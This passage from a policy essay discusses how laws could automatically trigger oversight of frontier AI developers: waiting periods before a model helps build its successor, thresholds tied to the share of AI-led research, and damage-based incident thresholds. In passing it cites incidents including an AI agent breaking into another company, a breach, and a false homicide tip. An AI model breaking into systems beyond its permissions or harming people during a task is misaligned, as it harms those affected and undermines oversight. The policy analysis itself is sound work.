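These conclusions conflict only if a law has to settle everything at once. Congress could create the powers now and let an agency revise the technical requirements later, as the FRONTIER Act does by requiring Commerce to review the minimum content of safety frameworks every year. But the agency would still have to choose to use its powers, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't require it to. The Secretary may decline to act even after a licensed verifier has warned of an imminent catastrophic risk. Incident reports from smaller developers don't have to go to the Secretary.

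### Deciding in advance what a finding will trigger

A legislature can write into law which findings will trigger which powers. American unemployment insurance partly works this way. When a state's unemployment rate passes a set level, people who have used up their ordinary benefits qualify for more weeks without further action by Congress.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes something similar for AI research. Its principles for legislation include a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to improve the next one. The wait would begin once a model advances the frontier, without any official having to order it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment and has delayed training its next model by at least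 six weeks.

The length of each wait matters. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines a case in which AI that can fully improve itself is only six model generations from a dangerous level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days to that process. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which might be long enough to pass a law.

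A trigger could also depend on how much research AI is doing. ARI wants developers to report measures of this, and a law could attach consequences to them. The thresholds below are invented.

| Share of research led by AI | What follows automatically |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | The developer reports every month instead of every quarter |
| 25 percent | Government examiners can read the AI agents' research logs |
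| 50 percent | A new model can't work on its successor for 60 days |

By Anthropic's estimates, such a law would have given examiners access by August 2026, but it might have given them little warning. If the share grew at a constant percentage rate from 1 to 26 percent over those six months, it rose from 10 to 25 percent in about seven weeks. A developer that filed quarterly could have been below the lowest threshold in one report and above the second threshold in the next, so the monthly reports would have started too late to help.

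This measure would also be easy to dispute. If an engineer approves an experiment that Claude proposed, designed and ran, the company could say the engineer led the work. Companies would have a strong reason to count that way once the number had consequences. Unemployment is a better trigger because a government agency measures it by a settled method and gains nothing from a low figure. An AI law would need an agency or an independent examiner to do the counting, so this remedy would depend on the same scarce expertise as audits.

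Even with an accurate measure, somebody has to choose the threshold for stopping a model. Suppose a test scores 20 new models a year, of which two are dangerous. A threshold of 50 would stop both dangerous models and six safe ones, while a threshold of 70 would stop one dangerous model and one safe one. The lower threshold is better if missing a dangerous model does more than five times as much harm as holding back a safe one. That is surely true if the danger is a possible pandemic, but three quarters of the stops would be mistakes, and angry companies would complain to legislators about all of them.

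Thresholds based on damage avoid many of those mistakes because few incidents meet them. Mowshowitz describes California's figures as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted lower ones, and the industry, which wanted higher ones. He thinks incidents such as the Hugging Face breach now give legislators real cases for testing thresholds. They could ask whether a proposed threshold would have covered the breach, the visa applications and the false homicide tip, and whether they would have wanted it to. The answers would probably differ by incident. An agent that breaks into another company could trigger an outside investigation, while an incomplete visa form might need only a report.

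Legislators can also change their minds. In 1985 Congress passed a law that cut federal spending automatically whenever the deficit was too far above a yearly target. Congress relaxed the targets in 1987 and abandoned them in 1990, when meeting them would have required very deep cuts. A Congress under pressure from AI companies could suspend a waiting period in the same way, but it would have to vote to do so. By contrast, under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a Secretary could disregard a verifier's warning by not answering it.
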